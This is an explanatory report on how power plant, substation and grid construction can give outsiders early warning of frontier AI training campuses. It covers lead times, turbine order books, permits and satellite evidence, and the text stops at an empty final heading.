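# Power plant and grid construction as early warning of frontier AI scaling

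## What must be built before a large AI training campus can run?

A training campus is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, with enough AI chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its day). Most campuses also run finished models for users. The largest now need about as much electricity as a big city, and the power plants, high-voltage lines and substations that supply it have to be built. That work takes months or years, much of it needs official permission, and most of it is visible from outside. A government or forecaster who wants early notice of frontier scaling (growth in the computing power used to train frontier models) can therefore watch this construction.

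### Why the chips sit together

A recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, the job would take about 400 million years. To shorten it, companies split the work among hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Experiments and abandoned models use many times as much computing power as the run that produces the released model.

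The chips have to pass data to one another quickly, so builders pack them tightly. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about what 100 American homes use. Racks in ordinary data centers commonly draw 10 kilowatts. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organization that produces much of the public data on these sites.

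Companies could instead split a training run between distant sites linked by fiber-optic cable. In November 2025 Epoch AI guessed, without much confidence, that single-site training would stay the norm for about two more years, because the largest sites were growing fast enough and long links add points of failure. Splitting a run lets a company use spare power in several places, and the more companies do it, the less the size of any one campus indicates about the size of a model.

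According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. That is roughly 3.3 times the computing capacity and 2.3 times the power each year. Newer chips do more work per watt, which presumably explains most of the gap. Someone who counts only megawatts will therefore underestimate the growth in computing capacity.

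### How to measure a campus

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gets from the first to the second with a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness:

facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

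The default ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The two measures are easy to mix up, because utility documents will usually give the power for the whole facility, while the number of chips depends on IT power. Some IT power also goes to the ordinary processors and memory in the servers and to the switches that connect them. For a campus built on a standard Nvidia design, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' own power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by 1.4 for the facility, so each watt used by the chips requires 2.44 watts at the campus.

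Chips differ in performance, so analysts convert computing capacity into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that most frontier training uses. Epoch AI's estimates for late November 2026 give the power and computing capacity of the three campuses with the most IT power among those it tracks. The last column is the ratio of the two.

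| Campus | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

A rule of thumb is 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. If a cloud company asks for 600 MW of facility power, dividing by 1.2 gives 500 MW of IT power, enough for about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The figure could range from 395,000 to 620,000, depending on which row of the table the company's chips resemble. New Carlisle has the fewest H100-equivalents per megawatt because it uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, so it ranks third in computing capacity despite having the most power.

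At its full rated speed, Colossus 2 would perform 10^26 operations in about thirteen hours. Real training runs fall well short of rated speed, but a campus this size could still handle runs much larger than 10^26 operations, or run many experiments and serve paying customers alongside training.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares New Carlisle with San Diego, which draws about 800 MW on average. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW is its capacity rather than its average draw, and it excludes cooling. Applying the 1.2 ratio gives a facility capacity of about 1,240 MW. Tracked sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of capacity on average, which would be roughly 750 to 1,000 MW for New Carlisle, so the comparison is about right.

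These figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For New Carlisle, that means roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain. "Largest" here means largest in Epoch AI's database, which Epoch AI thinks covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

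### From the power plant to the rack

A power plant generates electricity at around 25,000 volts, and transmission lines carry it at up to 765,000, according to University of Idaho's *Energy Sustainability*. Transformers raise the voltage to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. Power equals voltage times current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the heat lost rises with the square of the current. Going from 25,000 to 345,000 volts cuts the current by a factor of about 14 and the heat lost in a given wire by a factor of about 190.

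The other end of the line connects to a substation, a fenced yard of transformers, switches and protective equipment. Substations can step voltage up or down, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A town's substation feeds the distribution lines on wooden poles. A large campus needs so much power that it connects directly to the high-voltage system through its own substation, then lowers the voltage in stages on the way to the buildings. Power supplies in the racks convert the electricity to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

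New Carlisle shows what such a connection involves. The local utility belongs to American Electric Power (AEP), and PJM operates the regional grid. Slides from PJM's planning meeting on October 8, 2024 (PJM, 2024) record that a customer had asked for 1,100 MW in the New Carlisle area, with first service by December 15, 2026. AEP proposed two new 345,000-volt stations. One of them, Larrison Drive, would serve 550 MW at an estimated cost of $70 million, which covered sixteen circuit breakers, six meters, six connections to the customer's own station, and cutting two existing transmission lines to route them through the new station. The chips cannot run without this work, though it costs little next to the campus, whose total capital cost Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts at $39 billion so far.

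Utilities may also have to build power plants to supply the campus. AEP tells its Indiana customers that demand of this kind requires it to invest in additional generation as well as new transmission. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building both for a Meta campus. State regulators voted 4 to 1 on August 20, 2025 to let it build three 754 MW gas plants, a 500,000-volt line and a substation, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The plants alone cost $3.2 billion.

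### Who builds it and who says yes

Power plant ownership varies by state. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) explain in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a guide for the US Congress, that utilities once owned everything from the power plant to the customer's meter. In many states, independent companies now compete to generate power, while monopoly utilities still run most transmission and distribution. The campus developer builds everything on its own side of the grid connection.

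States and localities grant most of the necessary approvals. States decide where power plants go and what kind they are, and they oversee utilities' sales to final customers, including data centers of any size, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It does not choose sites, apart from a limited backstop power over certain interstate lines, according to JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*. Most of Texas is outside FERC's jurisdiction because the Texas grid trades very little power with its neighbors. Some plants, such as nuclear ones, also need a federal license. The campus itself needs building and water permits, and normally an air permit for its diesel backup generators.

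Before any of this, the developer has to ask the utility for a connection. The utility checks whether the new demand would strain the system in its few worst hours of the year, typically on hot summer afternoons and cold winter nights. If it would, the developer has to wait until the utility has built more capacity. The list of projects waiting for study or approval is called the interconnection queue. Lawson and colleagues note that grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center. This difference is why the power supply is worth watching.

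The rules for these requests are changing quickly, so an outsider who learns to read today's paperwork may have to relearn it. In June 2026 FERC ordered grid operators to fix their rules (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). In October it rejected most of a PJM plan for cutting off large customers that lack matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM then proposed to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review, one of several grid operator filings reported in November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

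### Grid power and on-site power

Most developers prefer a grid-supplied campus, which buys electricity delivered over the public network. Some also sign a power purchase agreement with a particular plant, but the plant feeds the grid and the campus draws from it, so the campus still needs the same lines and substations as any other large customer.

On-site power, which the industry calls "behind the meter," reaches the campus without passing through the public grid. The plant can be on the campus or some distance away, connected by a dedicated line. Developers usually choose natural gas, in large part because a campus with its own turbines can start before the utility has finished its work. Backup generators don't count as on-site power in this sense, because they run for a few hours in emergencies rather than supplying the campus for most of the year.

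Many campuses use both on-site power and the grid. Stargate Abilene's developers planned to start on gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid as the campus grew. Epoch AI finds that a campus with its own plant will almost always join the grid at some point, so it will still need a substation nearby, though perhaps only after the first models have trained there.

### Lead time and warning time

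Lead time is the time from ordering equipment, or requesting a grid connection, to having it in service. Warning time runs from the first evidence an outsider could have recognized to the date when the campus, or a stated part of it, starts running:

warning time = operating date − date of first recognizable evidence

An invented case shows how much lead time and warning time can differ. In January 2027 a company asks a utility for 500 MW, and the utility orders transformers the same month. Both keep the request confidential. In March 2028 the utility asks the state for permission to build the substation, and its public filing gives outsiders their first information about the project, including its location and load. The substation enters service in January 2030, and the first buildings start up that month. The lead time is 36 months, but the warning time is 22 months because the first 14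 months were private.

If nobody reads the filing until January 2029, the warning time is still 22 months, but the first reader has only 12 of those months left. If the second half of the campus starts in January 2031, the warning time for the full campus is 34 months, so any figure has to be labeled with the part of the campus it covers. Warning time can also exceed the equipment's lead time, as when a company announces its campus before ordering anything.

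The word "recognizable" in the definition is hard to apply. A cleared field could become a warehouse, but after a campus has opened there, it is easy to think that anyone should have recognized the clearing as an early sign.

### What a warning can tell

A warning might reveal only that something is coming, for example when a utility raises its regional demand forecast without listing any sites. It might also reveal the campus's location, size and start date, or whose models will run there. Outsiders may learn some of this years before the rest.

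The 2024 slides identified the location of the New Carlisle campus, and they gave a size and a date that both need some interpretation. If the 1,100 MW is facility power, Amazon's usual ratio of facility power to IT power implies about 920 MW of IT power. That would run about 720,000 H100-equivalents with the chips now at New Carlisle, or nearly 1.1 million with chips like those at Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's timeline, the campus already had chips running in June 2025, so December 2026 can only be the start of service for the sites in that request.

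The slides did not name the customer, but a reader could have guessed that it was Amazon, whose cloud business had announced an $11 billion campus just west of New Carlisle that April. The request's title also refers to a "Site 201," and Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station* lists an Amazon building there with the code SBN201. Together, these details strongly suggest that the customer was Amazon. Identifying Amazon does not show whose models the campus serves, because Anthropic uses the chips that Amazon owns.

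The company using a campus can also change after the power is turned on. xAI trained its model Grok 4 at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a competitor, as the site's user.

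## How long do power plants, substations and transmission lines take?

Before a power project can start operating, engineers study whether the grid can handle the new plant or customer, officials decide on permits, factories make the equipment, and crews build and test everything on site. The table gives rough times for recent American projects.

| Project | Study and permits | Manufacturing | Work on site |
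|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas plant | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 5 years or more | 2 to 3 years, including up to 18 months after the turbine arrives |
| High-voltage transformer | none of its own | 2 to 3 years | a few months |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | none of its own | 2 to 3 years | weeks |
| Substation for a campus | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years, mostly for transformers and breakers | 1 to 2 years |
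| Long transmission line | 5 to 15 years | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Large nuclear plant | 4 years or more | overlaps with construction | about 10 years |

Adding up a row overstates the total, because much of the work overlaps. Crews can pour a gas plant's foundations, for example, while the turbine is still in the factory.

### Gas turbines

A gas turbine burns natural gas in compressed air, and the hot gas spins a shaft connected to a generator. The largest, called heavy-duty turbines, produce several hundred megawatts each, so about three could supply a 1 GW campus. According to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026), only three companies make them for the world market: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi.

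Just after the pandemic, buyers waited about two years for a new gas turbine installation. By mid-2026 the wait was five years or more, and Mitsubishi was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, according to a regional head of the company interviewed in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

Siemens Energy has given different wait times for gas turbines. In April 2026, a sales executive said the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031 (Womack, 2026, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*). By August, the company's stated wait was about three years (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). Turbine size may explain some of the difference, since much of the company's recent factory expansion is for medium-sized turbines. Some customers also pay extra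 for earlier delivery.

A heavy-duty turbine can need another 18 months on site before it runs, according to GE Vernova (2026). The company expects those it ships in 2030 and 2031 to enter service in 2032 and 2033. Smaller turbines adapted from jet engines can be running about six months after they ship, and some customers buy them to supply power in the meantime.

### How many years of work the turbine makers have

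At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had 116 GW of turbines under contract, with 53 GW in firm orders and 63 GW in slot reservations, which are paid claims on a future delivery. It has just raised its output to 20 GW a year and plans to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Dividing the order book by yearly output gives the simplest estimate of the wait.

| Order book | Size (GW) | Years at present output | Years at planned output |
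|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, orders and reservations | 116 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| GE Vernova, firm orders only | 53 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Siemens Energy, firm orders | 69 | 4.3 to 4.6 | no planned figure in GW |
| Mitsubishi | 35 | no output figure in GW | half as long as at its 2024 output |

For GE Vernova the actual figure is between the two columns, because output will rise in steps. If output in 2029 is the same as in 2028, the factories would ship 10 GW from July 2026 to the end of that year. The total would reach 30 GW by the end of 2027, 54 GW by the end of 2028, 78 GW by the end of 2029 and 108 GW by the end of 2030. The last 8 GW would take until about April 2031, which fits the company's statement that its agreements now run into 2031. The firm orders alone would keep the factories busy only until late 2028.

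GE Vernova has been signing turbine contracts faster than it ships turbines. GE Vernova (2025) expected to finish 2025 with about 80 GW under contract, and GE Vernova (2026) had 100 GW by the end of March. In the second quarter it signed agreements for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW, so the quarter added about ten months of work at the new rate. It expected to have at least 125 GW under contract by the end of 2026. Orders have since slowed but remained strong, judging by Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

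Siemens Energy's 69 GW isn't directly comparable to GE Vernova's 116 GW because it apparently includes only firm orders, not reservations. The company had about 60 GW of orders at the end of March, then booked 15 GW and shipped 6 GW over the next three months. It expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). That is about six years of work at this year's output of 15 to 16 GW, similar to GE Vernova. The stated three-year wait is closer to the 2.9 years it would take to clear the firm orders if the company kept shipping 6 GW a quarter, as it did in the latest one.

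The Mitsubishi figure is the least certain of the three. Jaffe gives 35 GW for the company's large turbine orders but 32 GW for all its turbine orders, and these can't both be right. Mitsubishi plans to double its 2024 capacity, although its finance chief warned that this did not mean it would immediately book twice as many orders.

### Transformers, switchgear and substations

Even a campus that needs no new power plant will usually need transformers. Large ones are slow to make because manufacturers design many of them for a particular substation, wind the coils partly by hand and test each unit at full voltage before shipping. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that in the second quarter of 2025 American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for a power transformer and 144 weeks (about two and three-quarter years) for the type that raises voltage at a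 power plant.

Switchgear connects and disconnects parts of a circuit. Its most important parts are circuit breakers, which cut the current during a fault. In late 2023, the wait for a high-voltage breaker was nearly three years. Manufacturers have been adding capacity since. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of one common type of switchgear in 2025 and planned about 10,500 for 2026, but it still had a $5 billion backlog for that type, enough for several years of growth. It has also started filling American transformer orders from its factories abroad.

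Data centers are a bigger share of GE Vernova's grid and electrical equipment business than of its turbine business. They accounted for about $5 billion of the roughly $14 billion in orders for that equipment in the first half of 2026. Some of the equipment goes inside data center campuses, so not all of that money is for new substations.

A utility that has the equipment, or a firm delivery date for it, can build a substation fairly quickly. At New Carlisle, the customer wanted first service only 26 months after the date of the planning slides. AEP could tap existing lines nearby, so it didn't have to acquire a long route for a new one.

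### Lines, reactors and grid connections

Long transmission lines take far longer, mainly because they cross many properties and jurisdictions, and any landowner or authority along the route can delay them. The SunZia line, which carries wind power about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, took more than fifteen years to plan and permit before construction began in 2023, while construction itself was scheduled to take only about three years. A short line from a campus to the nearest substation needs the same kinds of permission but involves fewer landowners, and a utility may already own the land.

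Nuclear plants are slow to license and slow to build. The Vogtle plant in Georgia has the newest large reactors in the United States. Its owners applied for a license in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. Workers poured the first concrete for Unit 3 in 2013, and the unit entered commercial service in July 2023, more than fifteen years after the application. Smaller reactors may go faster. Ontario's first one received its construction license in April 2025, with completion targeted for late 2030. Hardly any data center campus starting up before 2030 can depend on a new reactor.

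The wait for a grid connection depends on where the customer is. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the huge cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, warned that connecting a new data center of more than 100 MW could take up to seven years. A customer beside a strong substation with spare capacity might wait only a year or two. Power plants also have to wait. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical plant finished in 2023 had taken nearly five years from connection request to operation, including construction, compared with less than two years for plants finished in 2008. PJM's proposed one-year review would shorten the study stage but would not speed up transformer deliveries.

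### A worked schedule for a 1 GW campus

Suppose a developer asks a utility in January 2027 for 1 GW of facility power, which is about 830 MW of IT power if the ratio of facility to IT power is 1.2. The region has enough power plants, but the campus needs a substation and a ten-mile transmission line. The durations in this example are invented but fall within the ranges given above.

| Work | Starts | Ends | Months |
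|---|---|---|---|
| Utility studies the request | January 2027 | January 2028 | 12 |
| Utility gets state approval and land | January 2028 | January 2029 | 12 |
| Crews build the line and the substation's foundations | January 2029 | April 2030 | 15 |
| Factories make transformers and breakers | January 2028 | July 2030 | 30 |
| Crews install and test them | July 2030 | January 2031 | 6 |
| Developer gets permits and puts up the buildings | January 2027 | January 2030 | 36 |

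One after another, these jobs would take 111 months, or more than nine years. The real total is 48 months. Once the study is finished, the utility seeks approval and builds while the factories work, so only the slower of those two branches counts:

months until power = study + the longer of (approval + building) and manufacturing + installation

months until power = 12 + the longer of (12 + 15) and 30 + 6 = 48

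In this case, the study, transformer manufacturing and installation form the critical path, the chain of jobs that sets the finishing date. The buildings are ready a year before power is available.

Shortening one job on the critical path often speeds up the whole project by less than the time saved on that job. If the developer pays the utility to order the transformers in January 2027, before the study is complete, they arrive twelve months earlier. But the campus gets power only three months earlier, in October 2030, because it still has to wait for the line. Ordering early is also risky, since the study might show that different equipment is needed.

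A new power plant can delay the campus by years. Suppose the study finds that the region needs a new gas plant, the utility signs for turbines in January 2028 and delivery takes five years. After 18 months of work on site, the plant starts in July 2034, three and a half years after everything else is ready. But if the utility already holds a delivery slot for July 2029, the plant can start in January 2031 and doesn't delay the campus.

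### Why a five-year wait does not give five years' warning

In that last case, the utility might have reserved its turbines in January 2025. They would have arrived 54 months after the reservation and entered service 72 months after it. If the first public evidence of the campus were the utility's application to the state in January 2028, outsiders would still get only 36 months of warning. The turbines would not have been tied to any campus during the early part of the wait.

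This happens because a reservation doesn't require a finished plan. GE Vernova (2026) told an investor conference that customers have often put down 20 to 25 percent of the turbine's price before hiring a construction contractor, and that they may not know where their gas will come from. Some have not chosen a site either. A company that expects to need power somewhere in 2030 has good reason to reserve a turbine before it finds land. If its project fails, it may be able to sell the reservation to another developer, usually with the manufacturer's agreement, and the turbine then goes to a different campus or to a buyer that isn't building one.

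By a rough estimate, new reservations made up about 17 GW of GE Vernova's roughly 20 GW of new agreements in the second quarter of 2026. Total reservations rose from 56 to 63 GW that quarter, even though customers turned 10 GW of older reservations into firm orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

A firm order is better evidence of a real project than a reservation. GE Vernova does not count a reservation as an order until the customer has a credible schedule that includes pipelines and a construction contractor. Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations into orders within six to twelve months on average. In the last quarter of 2025 it converted 12 GW and took 12 GW of new reservations, according to tED Magazine's *Siemens Energy Reports Q1 FY 2026 Earnings*. These quarterly totals don't show which county a turbine is going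 to.

Most of the turbines may also be for customers other than data centers. GE Vernova's 116 GW is spread over about 100 customers in 26 countries, and only about 20 percent of it, or 23 GW, is for data centers. That figure probably misses some campuses, because a utility that buys turbines to serve a data center would presumably count among the "traditional customers" who make up the other 80 percent. Entergy's three gas plants for Meta's Louisiana campus, for example, could be counted there.

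Data centers' share of Siemens Energy's turbine orders is less clear. The sales executive whom Womack quotes said data center developers accounted for the bulk of the company's new turbine orders. In June, its head of investor relations called them an important contributor to growth but described demand as well diversified. The sales executive, a regional vice president, was speaking at a conference in Florida, so she may have meant mainly American orders. The United States supplied 40 percent of the gas division's orders in the last quarter of 2025. If nearly all the data center orders were American, they could make up most of the American orders and still be a minority worldwide.

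Builders can also shorten the wait by using the site of an old factory or power plant, which may come with a substation, high-voltage lines and permission to use them. If the 1 GW campus in the worked schedule had a suitable substation next door, the finishing date would depend on its own buildings, and it could start in January 2030. A utility that keeps spare transformers in stock, or regularly orders standard ones, can assign them to a campus that nobody had heard of when the manufacturer began making them.

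The Homer City coal plant in Pennsylvania closed in 2023 and left behind connections to two regional grids. In April 2025 its owners announced a gas plant of up to 4.5 GW on the site to serve data centers. They expected the first GE Vernova turbines in 2026 and the first power in 2027. An outsider who assumed that every new gas plant begins with a five-year wait would have predicted first power several years later than the owners did. Constellation announced in September 2024 that it would restart a reactor at Three Mile Island by 2028 to support Microsoft's data centers, and later moved the target to 2027. Even on the original schedule, the restart would take about a quarter as long as Vogtle did.

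### What the order books do show

Order books are much better at showing how much new gas generation the world can add in a given year. *Siemens und Siemens Energy* (Jendrischik, 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that the industry can make 60 to 70 GW of turbines a year and faces about 110 GW of orders. Siemens Energy expects annual additions of 110 to 120 GW in the coming years. The industry would have to raise output by about three quarters from Wood Mackenzie's capacity figure to reach that level, so the forecast is a better guide to demand than to what will be installed in 2028.

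Manufacturers can raise the limit, but only slowly and publicly. GE Vernova's 2028 increase depends on large metal castings and forgings that its suppliers will deliver in 2027. Its turbines then need up to 18 months on site before they can run. By late 2026, a forecaster can therefore put a fairly good upper bound on the number of large turbines that will start running before 2029, but won't know where most of them will be.

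Estimates of how much of this could go to AI are rougher. Siemens Energy puts demand from its ordinary markets at 70 to 80 GW a year, which leaves 30 to 50 GW for data centers and AI, or roughly 27 to 42 percent of its forecast. GE Vernova's comparable share is 20 percent. If data centers received 20 to 40 percent of the 60 to 70 GW that factories can make, they would get 12 to 28 GW of turbines a year. Dividing by 1.2 gives 10 to 23 GW of IT power, before allowing for spare turbines to cover breakdowns. That would be enough for about 10 to 22 campuses the size of New Carlisle every year, though many of those data centers would do ordinary cloud work.

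The limit applies only to large gas turbines. Campuses can also use small turbines and engines, solar and wind farms with batteries, restarted plants, and spare grid capacity outside peak hours. The limit is still a useful check on forecasts that rely on gas. For example, adding 40 GW of IT power in 2029 entirely from large gas plants would require 48 GW of turbines, or about 70 to 80 percent of what the world's factories can now make in a year.

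## What evidence does a campus leave before it runs?

Turbine order books give a rough upper limit on new gas power, but they contain almost no addresses. To find a particular campus, outsiders have to search local records and aerial or satellite images. The evidence usually appears in the order below, though developers often clear land before they have all their permits.

| Evidence | Who can see it | What it usually reveals |
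|---|---|---|
| Land purchases and options | Anyone who searches county deeds | Location and acreage |
| Connection request | The developer and the utility, and later the readers of grid planning papers | Power, rough location and start date |
| Utility, zoning and tax filings | Anyone, once officials post them | Floor area, new lines and completion dates |
| Air permit | Anyone, once the regulator posts it | Number of generators, turbines and sometimes cooling towers |
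| Land clearing | Anyone, in free satellite images | Start of work and size of the site |
| Substation | Anyone who has detailed images | Progress of the grid connection |
| Roofs | Anyone, in free satellite images | Number and size of buildings |
| Cooling equipment | Anyone who has detailed images | IT power |
| Signs of operation | Drone operators and the companies involved | Whether the chips are running |

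### Land deals and connection requests

The first evidence is often a deed under an unfamiliar name. In southeast Nebraska, the energy company Tenaska signed agreements covering more than 2,600 acres through two LLCs, according to county deed records that Grist examined. The deeds gave the land's location but not its intended use, and one landowner who turned the company down had heard talk of a business park. The agreements were only options to buy, so Tenaska could still drop the plan.

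A connection request normally includes a size in megawatts and a date, but at first only the developer and the utility have it. The Nebraska project became public because someone leaked documents from a private meeting of a public power district, according to the Flatwater Free Press' *Google proposes Nebraska data center requiring more power than all of Lincoln*. The documents named Google and Tenaska. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* gives the proposed size as 1,000 to 3,000 MW, a range too wide for estimating the number of chips, and the start date as 2029. It also notes that Google has not confirmed the project.

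Grid planning documents, such as PJM's slides on New Carlisle, are the usual public source of evidence about a campus before it runs. They can overstate how much will be built, because a developer may ask several utilities to supply the same campus.

### Filings and permits

Developers need permission from local government, and their applications often contain details that haven't been announced. In Minnesota, the City of Hermantown (2026) posted a presentation on a data center called Project Loon. It gave the floor area, type of cooling and expected daily water use, and listed substations and transmission lines among the site improvements. The floor area had fallen from 1.80 million square feet in the environmental review to 1.66 million, so an estimate based on the review would be about 8 percent too high.

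Tax and building filings can also provide dates. In Texas, builders give a state licensing agency their projects' expected completion dates. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, one filing gave a December 2025 date for work on the second building, and satellite images were consistent with it. The completion date filed for the fourth building had passed by late March 2026, but the building wasn't fully running. Construction completion dates don't include the time needed to install and test the chips.

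An air permit is often the most useful document, because the applicant has to list the equipment that pollutes. In March 2023, Nebraska issued a construction permit for 176 main backup generators at Google's Omaha campus. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from the state's environment department, covers only the 81 installed so far. An analyst who confuses planned generators with installed ones will miscount them by a factor of about two.

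The applicant was Westwood Solutions LLC, whose name doesn't reveal a link to Google. Local reporters had already found that link in city rezoning papers, which also described 2.2 million square feet of buildings and a utility switchyard, according to 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*. In July 2026 the state opened a month of public comment on 76 more main generators and 24 more cooling towers, according to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*. Satellite images from two months earlier showed only cleared land where Epoch AI expects the fourth and fifth buildings.

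Generators are an imperfect guide to a campus's power. Developers often install enough to cover peak demand, but Epoch AI finds that some install much less, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites.

### What satellites show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how much ordinary satellite photography can reveal at two sites. It follows the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates through construction and uses xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which was already running, as an exercise in identifying equipment. The author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an outside test of Epoch AI's methods.

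In May 2024, an image of Khazna's Ajman site showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which nobody could have recognized as a data center. Khazna announced the project that October, saying it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility. A free image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed earth and an outline of the site.

Khazna next announced, in April 2025, that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. The metal framing was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures," but the images showed that its original target of operating by the third quarter of 2025 was unrealistic. By April the company was already giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

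At Memphis, the local utility had published an aerial picture that labeled two substations, an existing one supplying 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A later satellite image showed a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so the study inferred another 150 MW, which the utility's announcement supported. Without a labeled substation of similar size at the same site, an analyst would have had to make a much rougher guess.

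Substations can be misleading in other ways. One beside a campus may serve a different customer, and in hot countries the equipment may be indoors. Some campuses inherit a substation, so there is no substation construction to notice. In Lordstown, Ohio, a planned Stargate site will probably use one already connected to a Foxconn plant, according to Epoch AI. The first substation at Abilene dates from 2022, two years before crews began clearing land for the present buildings.

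Images can also reveal more equipment than a company's permits allow. By April 2025, photographs from a chartered plane had shown 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1. The Federation reports that xAI had permission for 15. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

The Federation found satellite images better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. Clouds can block the view, and a recent detailed image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that such images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The Federation agrees that satellites can't see the chips, but argues that the images are useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. During construction, the foundations may show where the rows of racks will go.

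### How to tell whether a campus is running

Once the roof is on and the cooling equipment is in place, the outside of a building changes little. At Abilene, Epoch AI looked at the vehicles. Neatly parked cars beside the first building suggested that staff were working there, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second.

It is easy to misjudge when a building started running from how complete it looks. In spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene's third and fourth buildings had started on April 1 because they looked complete. Three weeks later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operating, which matched only the first two buildings. Epoch AI moved the date to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

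Heat cameras may help. SynMax, which sells data on energy projects, flew drones over two data center campuses in Ashburn, Virginia, in December 2025. An industry database listed November 28 as the start date for two Microsoft units there, but construction was still under way on December 16. A satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at 3.5-meter resolution, which the Federation thinks is sharp enough to show useful details of a data center.

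Cooling equipment gives a firmer check, because chips can't run at full power without it. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested reported that Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images found only about 350 MW of cooling capacity.

### How Epoch AI finds and dates a campus

Epoch AI usually begins a search with a lead from a news report, company announcement, social media post or commercial database. If the lead gives only a county, researchers search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land with buildings that matched those at an Amazon data center in Indiana. A search for one site sometimes turns up others. Researchers looking for a Meta campus in Ohio found Amazon and Microsoft projects nearby.

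Researchers then have to rule out a warehouse or factory. A modern AI data center usually has rows of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a line of backup generators beside each building and a substation nearby. A warehouse may be just as large, but trucks and loading areas surround it. Researchers look for all three data center features together because no single one is conclusive.

This test is better at distinguishing data centers from warehouses than AI data centers from conventional ones. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five conventional data centers and a tent-like building from its count for Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, after an industry expert explained that they didn't hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed. The correction lowered Epoch's projection of the campus's computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

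The researchers date construction by comparing images over time, noting when land clearing begins, when each roof is finished and when the surrounding equipment looks complete. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Omaha's first building was running about six months after its roof was finished, and the second after about eight months. The researchers often assume that a planned building will take as long to construct as an earlier one on the same campus.

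Epoch AI lists a planned campus only after construction has begun and if the campus has a significant chance of being finished. In practice, most of its coverage extends only two or three years ahead.

### How to get from fans to chips

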